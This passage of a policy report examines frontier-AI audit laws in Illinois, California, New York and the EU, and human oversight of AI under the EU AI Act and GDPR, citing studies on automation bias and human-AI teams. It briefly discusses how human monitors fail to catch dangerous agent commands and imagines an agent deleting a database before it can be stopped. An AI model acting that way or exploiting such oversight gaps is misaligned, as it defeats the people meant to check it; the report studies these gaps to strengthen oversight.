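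Device review depends on a defined task. A reviewer can compare two programs that look for lung tumours because both have the same intended use and a biopsy can show which is correct. A general-purpose model has no single predicate device to compare it with, and its tasks often have no agreed correct answer. The FDA refused to assume that methods for testing software that detects suspicious spots also work for software that scores how suspicious those spots are, so it would be odd to assume that they work for a model with thousands of uses.

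Change plans also work poorly for products built on general-purpose models, because the FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the developer can test. If the scan reader ran on another company's model, the scan reader's developer could not describe in advance how the model's next version would behave differently. The developer could keep using the old version only as long as the supplier offered it.

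An authority could still require approval for such models, and China shows that this is administratively possible for public chatbots. But China's pass marks mostly concern what a chatbot writes, so meeting them is little evidence of whether someone could use the model to attack a power grid. A mistaken approval would also be harder to undo than with a medical device, because a developer can withdraw software that reads medical scans from hospitals, but cannot recall downloaded copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) once it has published them.

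## Independent audits of AI developers

The law can require independent audits of companies that build general-purpose models, instead of requiring approval for each model. An auditor might check, for example, whether a company ran the safety tests it promised to run. Because the audit examines the company's practices and not the model itself, a developer can pass even if its model is dangerous.

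Audit laws differ in who can be an auditor, what criteria auditors use, who chooses and pays them, what they may see, and what happens after a bad report.

### Illinois

Illinois was the first US state to require independent audits of frontier developers. Its governor signed the law, SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires audits only of large frontier developers. These are companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk, and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The firm that sells the ranking program is far too small to be covered, but the supplier of its underlying model may be.

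From 1 January 2028, these companies must publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The Act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition applies only if the model contributes by helping someone make or release a weapon such as a pathogen, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping human control. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company identifies dangerous capabilities and protects its model weights.

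The annual audits start on the same date or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment must not depend on the result. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the developer's published documents. But the developer can require the auditor to read the material at the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

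The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority, describe the methods used and disclose any conflicts of interest. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It may remove trade secrets and details that could endanger security, provided it explains why. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can request access to the report, but the Act lets the developer redact the version they receive too.

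The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for example if a developer skips the audit or breaks its own framework. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2% of that. A critical audit report does not stop a developer from releasing a model, but Cooley warns that it could point regulators to weaknesses and serve as evidence in court. The Act sets no penalty for an auditor who writes a false report.

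### California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also require large frontier developers to publish frameworks. Neither requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier version of SB 53 did, but the legislature dropped the requirement. Without audits, states have to learn of broken promises in other ways, which in California include incident reports and protected whistleblowers. The Governor of California (2025) highlighted both when he signed the law.

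One obstacle to mandatory audits is a shortage of auditors and accepted methods. In *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes business groups that called the AI auditing sector "virtually non-existent". These groups oppose many AI bills, but independent evidence supports this claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that standards for how developers should work with outside assessors are only beginning to emerge. It also found that most assessments rely on public information and products, and that when assessors see confidential material, developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", although hardly any exist yet for frontier safety.

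California has begun by regulating auditors, through two laws enacted on 9 September 2026, SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. They may charge the companies they assess market rates, but not fees that depend on the result. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit done to a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. An earlier draft would have given certified developers some protection from liability.

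AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may offer or conduct audits of the internal controls that a company needs to comply with California law. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) shows that they may not audit their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. An earlier version also barred them from joining the client for a year after the audit, but the final text does not. Auditors must disclose any important evidence they could not obtain, which the Illinois law does not expressly require. Registration is not a state endorsement, and the law does not require auditors to pass an examination.

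### The European code of practice

In the European Union, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. The code commits them to assign responsibility for overseeing this risk to the board or a similar body, and to assign responsibility for giving that body assurance, or independent confirmation, that the whole risk management process works. The company's own internal auditors can provide this assurance, with outside help only "as appropriate".

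The code also calls for outside evaluators to test the model itself. Outside evaluation isn't needed if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if the company searches early enough but finds no one qualified. The evaluators need enough access, information and time to test properly, but the company still chooses them.

| Regime | Who checks | Against what | Who chooses and pays | Access | After a bad result |
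|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, SB 315 | An outside auditor, yearly from 2028 | The Act and the company's framework | The company | All material reasonably necessary | Publication with redactions; possible penalties for violations |
| California, SB 53; New York, RAISE | No mandatory auditor | – | – | – | Possible penalties if the state discovers a violation |
| California, SB 813 | A designated organisation, if the company wants one | Methods the organisation submits to the state | The company | By agreement | No automatic penalty; courts may consider the audit |
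| EU code of practice | Internal assurance staff and, for many models, outside evaluators | The code and the company's framework | The company | Enough for proper testing | The AI Office can investigate and seek changes or fines under the AI Act |

### Auditing a weak framework

A central weakness of Illinois-style audits is that a company can pass by setting itself an easy standard. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to ask each new model 50 questions about making dangerous pathogens, and to withhold any model that answers 40 or more correctly. If a model answers 39 correctly and the company releases it, the auditor can truthfully report that the company kept its promise, even if the model would greatly help an attacker. The Act requires the framework to describe thresholds for dangerous capabilities but does not set their level.

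Supporters of such audits can reply that the framework is public, so outside experts can criticise a weak threshold. An auditor can check whether the company asked the 50 questions and counted the answers honestly, which those experts cannot see. Good thresholds would also be hard to write into a statute while researchers still disagree about how to measure the danger.

This is a good reason to have the audits, but it does not remove the weakness. Illinois can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, which gives company lawyers a reason to keep the promises vague. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

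A better solution is to have the auditor judge the framework as well. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the AI company Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that outside evaluators publish a review of each developer's risk report and state where they disagree with it. Under a draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, licensed auditors would assess whether each framework is adequate as part of twice-yearly checks. But an opinion on adequacy is easier to influence than a finding of fact, so auditors would need to be even more independent of the companies that pay them.

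### Whether paid auditors tell the truth

The best evidence on this question comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there have had to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, a firm can audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors can lose their certificates for false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, often less than it cost to take and analyse the samples, which suggests that some auditors skipped the measurements.

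Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, reported a two-year experiment with 473 plants. They put half of the plants, chosen at random, under new rules:

- Each plant had to use an auditor assigned to it at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a flat fee that covered the measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent technicians repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
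- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported pollution below the legal limit in 29% of audits, often only just below it. The new rules cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come simply from using more honest auditors. Plants under the new rules also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest plants, which risked the harshest penalties, made the largest cuts.

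The experiment tested all the changes together, so it cannot show how much each contributed, although Duflo and colleagues found some non-experimental evidence that paying for accuracy helped. The results may also apply only partly to AI. A technician can return to a chimney and measure it again, but there is no comparable way to recheck an auditor's opinion that a safety team has real authority. Factual findings, such as which version of a model the company tested and what it scored, are easier to recheck. Random assignment would also be less effective with only a handful of frontier developers and few qualified auditors, because the same auditors and developers would keep meeting.

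### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of AI hiring tools since July 2023. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups or, if it gives scores, how often each group scores above the median. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get its impact ratio. US agencies often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but the city's law sets no minimum.

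The program that ranks job applicants could do well in such an audit. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 10% of the men and 20% of the women have a career gap. Of the applicants without a gap, 56% score above the median, compared with only 16% of those with one. The share of women who score above the median is then 0.8 × 56% + 0.2 × 16% = 48%, and the share of men is 0.9 × 56% + 0.1 × 16% = 52%. The impact ratio for women is 48/52, or about 0.92, which looks harmless. The auditor's calculation is correct, but the law does not require the audit to examine career gaps.

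Few employers publish audits. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) found 116 audits published by early November 2024, in a search that took hundreds of hours. These audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The paper also found that many tools could fall below the 0.8 mark if the audits included applicants whose sex or ethnicity was unknown.

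These numbers do not show how many employers broke the law. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and that employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer that says its recruiters give more weight to interviews than to the tool's ranking may therefore have no duty to commission an audit. Even when an employer commissions one, the city's rules let the auditor decide how to access the tool and what evidence to collect, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024).

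The city also enforced the law poorly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential cases, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026).

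### The PIP breast implants

Inspectors can also miss fraud when they examine a company's procedures but not its products. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company, secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. Several hundred thousand women worldwide received PIP implants before French authorities took them off the market in 2010. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland, acting as the notified body, had certified PIP's quality system. Its inspectors visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, but did not examine its business records or order tests of the implants. The purchase records could have shown that PIP had bought far too little medical gel for the number of implants it sold.

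In *Schmitt* (2017), a German patient's case against TÜV Rheinland, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test products or examine business records. But it must take all necessary steps once there is evidence that a device may not comply with the law. The court added that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when they owe patients compensation. The German courts rejected this patient's claim, whereas a Paris appeal court found TÜV Rheinland negligent in 2021.

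Under the *Schmitt* ruling, an inspector may have no duty to look where the warning signs are. The EU later closed much of this gap for medical devices by requiring notified bodies to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years, a rule that will apply to the developer of the scan reader. The AI Act's own procedure for biometric systems requires periodic audits but does not require any of them to be unannounced.

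### Rules for better audits

The Gujarat results suggest that a public body, not the developer, should choose the auditor and set the fee. Illinois could fund this with a levy on large frontier developers, since SB 315 already makes them share the state's cost of administering the Act. Anthropic's proposal also mentions pooled funding, so that evaluators do not depend on any one developer.

Someone should also recheck a random sample of each auditor's factual findings, and auditors who report falsely should lose money or their right to practise. Suppose a lenient report keeps a client worth $2 million in future fees, and one report in five is rechecked closely enough to expose the leniency. Leniency is then unprofitable only if the penalty costs the auditor more than $10 million ($2 million / 0.2). California's register will allow the state to remove auditors who break its rules, but it does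 not provide for random rechecks.

The PIP case shows why auditors need original records and the right to arrive unannounced. For an AI developer, the equivalent of purchase records would be computing logs, which show what models the company trained and when it tested them. An auditor could compare these logs with the safety reports to find models or failed tests that the company left out. SB 315 probably gives auditors access to such logs on request, but it doesn't require auditors to check them and doesn't mention surprise visits.

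New York's experience suggests that companies shouldn't decide for themselves whether the law covers them. Illinois does better because its law determines coverage by computing power and revenue, which are easier to verify than how much a recruiter relied on a score. The state will also publish a list of registered large frontier developers. But each company will post its audit report on its own website, as New York employers do. A central public archive would make missing reports easy to spot and prevent companies from quietly replacing old ones, which Gerchick and colleagues saw happen in New York.

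## Human oversight: what is required and how well it works

Auditors may review a company's practices once a year, but someone also has to deal with a system's mistakes while it is running. The AI Act calls this human oversight and relies on people such as recruiters and radiologists to do it.

### Three forms of oversight

A person can oversee an AI system by approving each decision before it takes effect, like a radiologist who signs every report that the scan reader helped to prepare. Alternatively, a person can watch the system work and intervene when something goes wrong, like the safety driver in a self-driving test car, or set limits in advance and review the results later. For example, an employer might let the ranking program reject applicants who lack a required licence, and have a recruiter check a sample of the rejections every month. Engineers often say that a human who approves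 decisions is "in the loop" and one who watches is "on the loop".

Requiring a person to approve each decision gives them the most control over each case but takes the most time. Monitoring the system as it runs works only if the person can react before the harm happens. Reviewing decisions afterwards is too late for the first people affected, but it can reveal patterns that don't show up in single cases. A recruiter who opens one file at a time may never notice that the system ranks parents low, but a monthly comparison of applicants with and without career gaps would show it.

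### What the developer must build in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight is meant especially to address risks that remain after the developer has met the Act's other requirements. How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, autonomy and context of use.

The developer can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The scan reader might display the area it marked and a confidence score. Its developer might also tell hospitals to have radiologists look at each scan before seeing the program's marks.

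As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the overseer to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and watch for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when it is wrong;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

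The words "safe state" matter most for systems that control something physical, since cutting the power to a surgical robot during an operation could hurt the patient. Stopping the ranking program is easy because a recruiter can still read the applications.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so a system can comply if people only monitor it and interrupt it when needed. Setting limits and reviewing results later would probably not be enough, because people must be able to oversee the system while it is in use. While developers wait for a harmonised standard on oversight, they can consult the *Human oversight guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency.

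The rule is stricter for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a surveillance camera to a name. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker misses 10% of false matches and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1%. If the second checker trusts the first, the figure stays near 10%. Where EU or national lawmakers consider the two-person rule disproportionate, they can waive it for police, migration, border control and asylum authorities, although a false match by one of these authorities can lead to someone being wrongly detained.

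### Whom the deployer must assign

A developer can build an override into a system but cannot ensure that staff will feel able to use it. The European Commission's *Article 26* therefore requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk even when used as instructed. Beyond these duties, the deployer may organise oversight as it likes.

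Suppose the ranking program lets recruiters move applicants up the list, but the employer reprimands anyone who does so often. The developer may have met its duty under Article 14, but the employer has breached Article 26 because its recruiters lack real authority. The Act is less clear about how much time recruiters must have. A recruiter who must check 400 applications in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. The Act sets no minimum time per application, although a lawyer could argue that the "support" required by Article 26 includes enough time to do the job.

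### Decisions made by a machine alone

People often confuse these duties with Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

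Article 14 of the AI Act covers what an overseer is able to do, while Article 22 of the GDPR covers whether a person took part in the decision at all. If the ranking program automatically rejects applicants while a recruiter watches a dashboard with a stop button, the program may satisfy Article 14, but the employer may still breach Article 22. If an untrained recruiter reads every application and makes the decisions herself, Article 22 does not apply, but her employer has breached Article 26 of the AI Act.

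The leading judgment on Article 22 is the CJEU's *Case C‑634/21* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. When she asked how the agency had arrived at her score, it cited trade secrecy and gave her only an outline. It also argued that its customers made the decisions. The German court found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

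The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, companies could avoid Article 22 by dividing the work between them. The agency would owe the woman no explanation because it had not decided anything, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score was calculated. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person concerned never invokes it.

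The judgment was about credit, but its reasoning could also apply to the ranking program. If the recruiter opens only the top 30 files, the employer probably needs one of the exceptions to reject everyone else. If the recruiter reads every file and regularly invites people from far down the list, the ranking is only advice. The judgment sets no threshold for how often a recruiter must depart from a ranking, so a court would have to look at what happens in practice.

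### What oversight has to achieve

Both laws assume that involving a person makes decisions safer or fairer. To reduce harm in this way, an overseer has to meet three conditions:

1. The overseer notices when the system is wrong.
2. The overseer has the time, knowledge and authority to act.
3. The overseer's interventions, taken together, improve the outcome.

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents, 23 of them proposed or enacted laws. He concluded that the policies had little empirical support, because most research suggested that people could not reliably perform the oversight the policies required. He also concluded that the policies gave governments a false sense of security about faulty algorithms and let them shift the blame to the human overseers.

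Green's point about false security is a stronger objection to Article 22 of the GDPR than to the AI Act, because adding a person can make a decision lawful that Article 22 would otherwise prohibit. The AI Act still requires the developer of a hiring system to check its data for bias when a recruiter oversees the system. Green's doubts about people's ability to oversee AI apply to both laws, and researchers have since tested them in several fields.

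### Noticing errors

Radiologists can find it very hard to ignore a wrong suggestion. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists classified breast scans with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 scans in the main test. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience classified about 80% of scans correctly. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced.

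Real systems are wrong less often than that, which probably makes their errors harder to notice. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2005), volunteers looked for objects in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. An overseer may therefore become less watchful as a system improves.

Newer evidence comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking actions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent, which asked for permission before it ran commands. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after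 50 or more earlier requests.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most requests with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that people review badly. The testers also worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and had less to lose than real users. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline during sessions is harder to explain by the artificial setting alone, and is consistent with reviewers getting tired or bored.

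The company also found that real users approve 97% of such requests, up from the 93% Anthropic gave in an earlier article. This number alone proves little, because most requests are harmless and a perfect reviewer would approve them too. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting work, so they do seem willing to disagree when asked one substantial question instead of a long series of small ones.

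In hiring, people can also adopt an AI system's bias. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which 528 people chose three of five candidates to interview. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names indicated their race. With neutral AI advice or none, participants chose candidates of different races at similar rates. When simulated AI advice strongly favoured one race, participants followed it in up to about 90% of cases.

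The European Commission's Joint Research Centre instead tested 1,411 professionals who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each made 12 choices between two applicants for a job or a loan. A third decided alone, a third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from an AI that favoured men and Germans. The applicants were real people who had earlier done sums or played a game about repaying money, and participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

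Participants followed the biased AI as often as the fair one, even though the researchers had warned them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, and with the biased AI they favoured men. The EU Policy Lab (2025), part of the Commission, concluded from the study that oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

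Yet even when the AI's advice clearly favoured one applicant, these professionals chose that person only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Participants overrode the fair AI partly to favour the kind of applicant they already preferred. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever AI they had. So an overseer can rely too little on a system and still pass on its bias, and the warning about automation bias that Article 14 envisages does not address both problems.

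### Time, knowledge and authority

In 2018 a self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona. According to The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, the car had been driving itself for almost 20 minutes when it alerted its safety driver, 0.2 seconds before the collision. That was too late for anyone to take over, so the driver could have prevented the death only by watching the road the whole time, which people find hard to do when a machine usually works without their help.

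Software agents create the same problem in an office. An agent that takes one action every five seconds takes 720 an hour, but a reviewer who needs 30 seconds to judge each action can check only 120. The agent must either wait for the reviewer or take most of its actions without review. A stop button doesn't solve this, because an agent can delete a customer database before anyone presses it.

As users gain experience with AI agents, they more often let them act without approval. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an Anthropic study in which new users let the coding agent run without approving its actions in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupt the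 agent more often during complex tasks. They have moved from approving actions to watching the agent work. That may be a sensible use of their attention, but it protects them only against harm that unfolds slowly enough for them to interrupt.

Even with plenty of time, an overseer may not know the right answer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for oversight, uses the example of a program trained on 1,000 earlier applicants that scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100%. The program may underrate an applicant, but a recruiter who sees a score of 58% has no correct score to compare it with, and learns how well applicants do the job only if the employer hires them.

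The standard for a fair decision is also uncertain. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) argues that an overseer who protects applicants' rights must apply European discrimination law, not the developer's chosen statistical measure of fairness. Courts have usually judged discrimination from the context and relied less on statistics. A recruiter working from a ranked list can hardly make that judgement for each applicant. The uncertain standard also makes automation bias difficult to prove, because one must first show that the output was wrong.

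An overseer's authority to override an AI depends on the employer. Gaudeul and colleagues held follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study. The interviewees saw themselves as representing their company, put its interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override an AI. A formal right to override may therefore change little if recruiters believe management wants them to follow the ranking.

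### Corrections and new errors

An overseer who corrects many of a system's errors can still increase the total number of errors by overturning correct decisions. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong. If the overseer corrects 60% of those errors (30) but also overturns 3% of the 950 correct decisions (28.5), the total falls only to 48.5. If the overseer corrects half of the errors instead, the total rises to 53.5.

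| | Errors at first | Corrected | Newly created | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overseer catches 60% | 50 | 30 | 28.5 | 48.5 |
| Overseer catches 50% | 50 | 25 | 28.5 | 53.5 |
| Better system, overseer catches 60% | 10 | 6 | 29.7 | 33.7 |

In general, if a system is wrong in a share *e* of cases and the overseer overturns a share *f* of its correct decisions, review reduces errors only if the catch rate is above

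*f* × (1 − *e*) / *e*

If a system is wrong in 5% of cases and the overseer wrongly overturns 3% of its correct decisions, the overseer must catch more than 57% of the errors to reduce the total number of errors. If the system improves until it is wrong in only 1% of cases, the overseer would have to catch more than 297% of the errors, which is impossible. The overseer could then help only by overturning far fewer correct decisions.

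This calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but often they are not. If the scan reader misses a tumour, a patient may die, whereas a radiologist who wrongly suspects one may cause only a needless second scan. If all 50 original errors are missed tumours and each is ten times as bad as a false alarm, correcting 30 of them prevents more than ten times the harm that about 28 new false alarms cause. For the ranking program, the two kinds of error are closer in severity, because moving one applicant up usually moves another off the shortlist.

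Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in standard deviations so that they could compare different tasks. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two working alone, person or AI, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The person had the final say in more than 95% of the systems.

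The relevant comparison depends on the alternative. If a hospital would otherwise use radiologists without AI, it is the gain of 0.64. If an employer would otherwise let the program decide alone, it is whether the recruiter improves on the program. Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI was more accurate, adding a person made its results worse by 0.54.

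For example, in one experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time when spotting fake hotel reviews and people were right 55% of the time, but together they reached only 69%. When identifying birds in the same experiment, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the AI. Showing people explanations or the AI's confidence made no significant difference, which is discouraging for developers who hope to comply with Article 14 mainly through a better display.

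The results varied widely between experiments, many of which used laboratory tasks unlike real work. Evidence from hospitals is more encouraging. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary breast screening, in which two radiologists read each scan, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, most scans went to one radiologist and those with the highest risk scores went to two. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that radiologists using the AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and did 44% fewer readings, with almost the same rate of false alarms. The trial shows that radiologists with AI can outperform radiologists without it, but it had no group in which the AI decided alone.

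### Overseers less accurate than the system

The finding that overseers help most when they are the better judges is a problem for human oversight as systems overtake professionals. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study of its diagnostic system, which asks questions and orders tests in simulated cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the system found the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 very difficult cases. Physicians were right in 36% with reference materials and 22% without. In more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

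Suppose such a physician reviews 100 of the difficult cases and replaces 10% of the system's 83 correct diagnoses with wrong ones, which adds 8.3 errors. To offset these, the physician must correct 8.3 of the system's 17 errors, or 49%. A physician who solves 36% of all the cases would therefore have to solve about half of those the system got wrong.

The study did not test this arrangement, because the physicians worked separately from the AI. They also worked without specialist colleagues, and the simulations did not measure whether patients recovered. A physician may recognise that a diagnosis is wrong without knowing the right one, and order another test. But the study undermines the assumption that any qualified professional can competently check an AI's work.

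An overseer can be less accurate overall and still know something the system does not. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an older OpenAI model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. R&D World adds that these figures are for diagnoses made when patients arrived, when little information was available, and that the model's lead shrank to between 2% and 10% later in their care. The model and the physicians both worked from written records. A doctor at the bedside can also see that a patient is getting worse. Similarly, a recruiter may know that a candidate's career gap coincided with a local factory closure.

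### Better oversight

The most direct improvement is **selective review**, in which people check only the cases where they are most likely to help. In the example with 1,000 decisions, suppose the system flags the 200 with the lowest confidence scores, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. The overseer corrects 60% of the 40 errors, or 24, and wrongly overturns 3% of the 160 correct decisions, or about 5. The total number of errors falls from 50 to about 31, compared with 48.5 when the overseer checks everything. The recruiter who had 72 seconds for each application would have six minutes, because only a fifth of them need review.

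Agarwal and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, an experiment with professional radiologists. The radiologists often gave the AI's predictions too little weight relative to their own judgement, so it was usually best to send each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, not to both. If the AI were a high-risk system, someone would still have to be able to monitor and stop it in the cases it handles.

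Selective review misses errors that a system makes with high confidence. For example, the ranking program may wrongly place an applicant with a career gap 140th and assign high confidence to that ranking. The employer should therefore also review a random sample of applications, including some from the bottom of the list, and compare the results for different groups.

**Planted errors** can keep reviewers alert and measure their performance. Airport security services have long inserted artificial images of weapons into baggage scans for this purpose. A hospital could add old scans with known tumours, paired with false AI results, to a radiologist's work, provided that it removes them before they reach a patient's record. The planted errors must also look like real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise only the planted ones.

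Measuring a catch rate accurately takes many planted errors. If a recruiter catches 30 of 50, the estimate is 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the recruiter's true rate could be above or below the 57% needed to reduce errors. Distinguishing 60% from 57% would take about 1,000 planted errors, which only a large employer or a developer with many customers could manage.

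The evidence for **training** is more modest. In the University of Washington experiment, bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their unconscious associations. The most experienced radiologists in the mammography study were best at resisting wrong suggestions, but even they failed to do so more than half the time. The Joint Research Centre's warning about biased advice did not make people follow that advice less. Regular practice without AI may matter more than warnings. In colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish centres, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found that doctors detected precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The comparison was not randomised, so something else may have contributed.

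Authorities could require evidence that oversight works. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes checks ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments. A checklist can confirm that the ranking program has an override button and that the recruiter attended a course, but a recruiter who approves everything could still pass. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", so authorities have a good argument for requiring measured results. For the riskiest uses, a developer should at least test typical overseers with planted errors and report how many errors the overseers catch and how many correct decisions they overturn.

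Green would go further with government algorithms. Before using one, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that any planned oversight works, and the public would have to review and approve the justification. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which has the information. But the process would be slow for routine software, and private employers have no comparable democratic procedure.

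### Accountability and the right to object

There are reasons besides accuracy to involve a person. *Better Together*, an article on fairness under the AI Act, connects human oversight with accountability and empathy as well as with correcting bias. The rejected applicant may want to explain the career gap to someone who can listen, give reasons and change the decision, rather than to someone who merely repeats the program's score.

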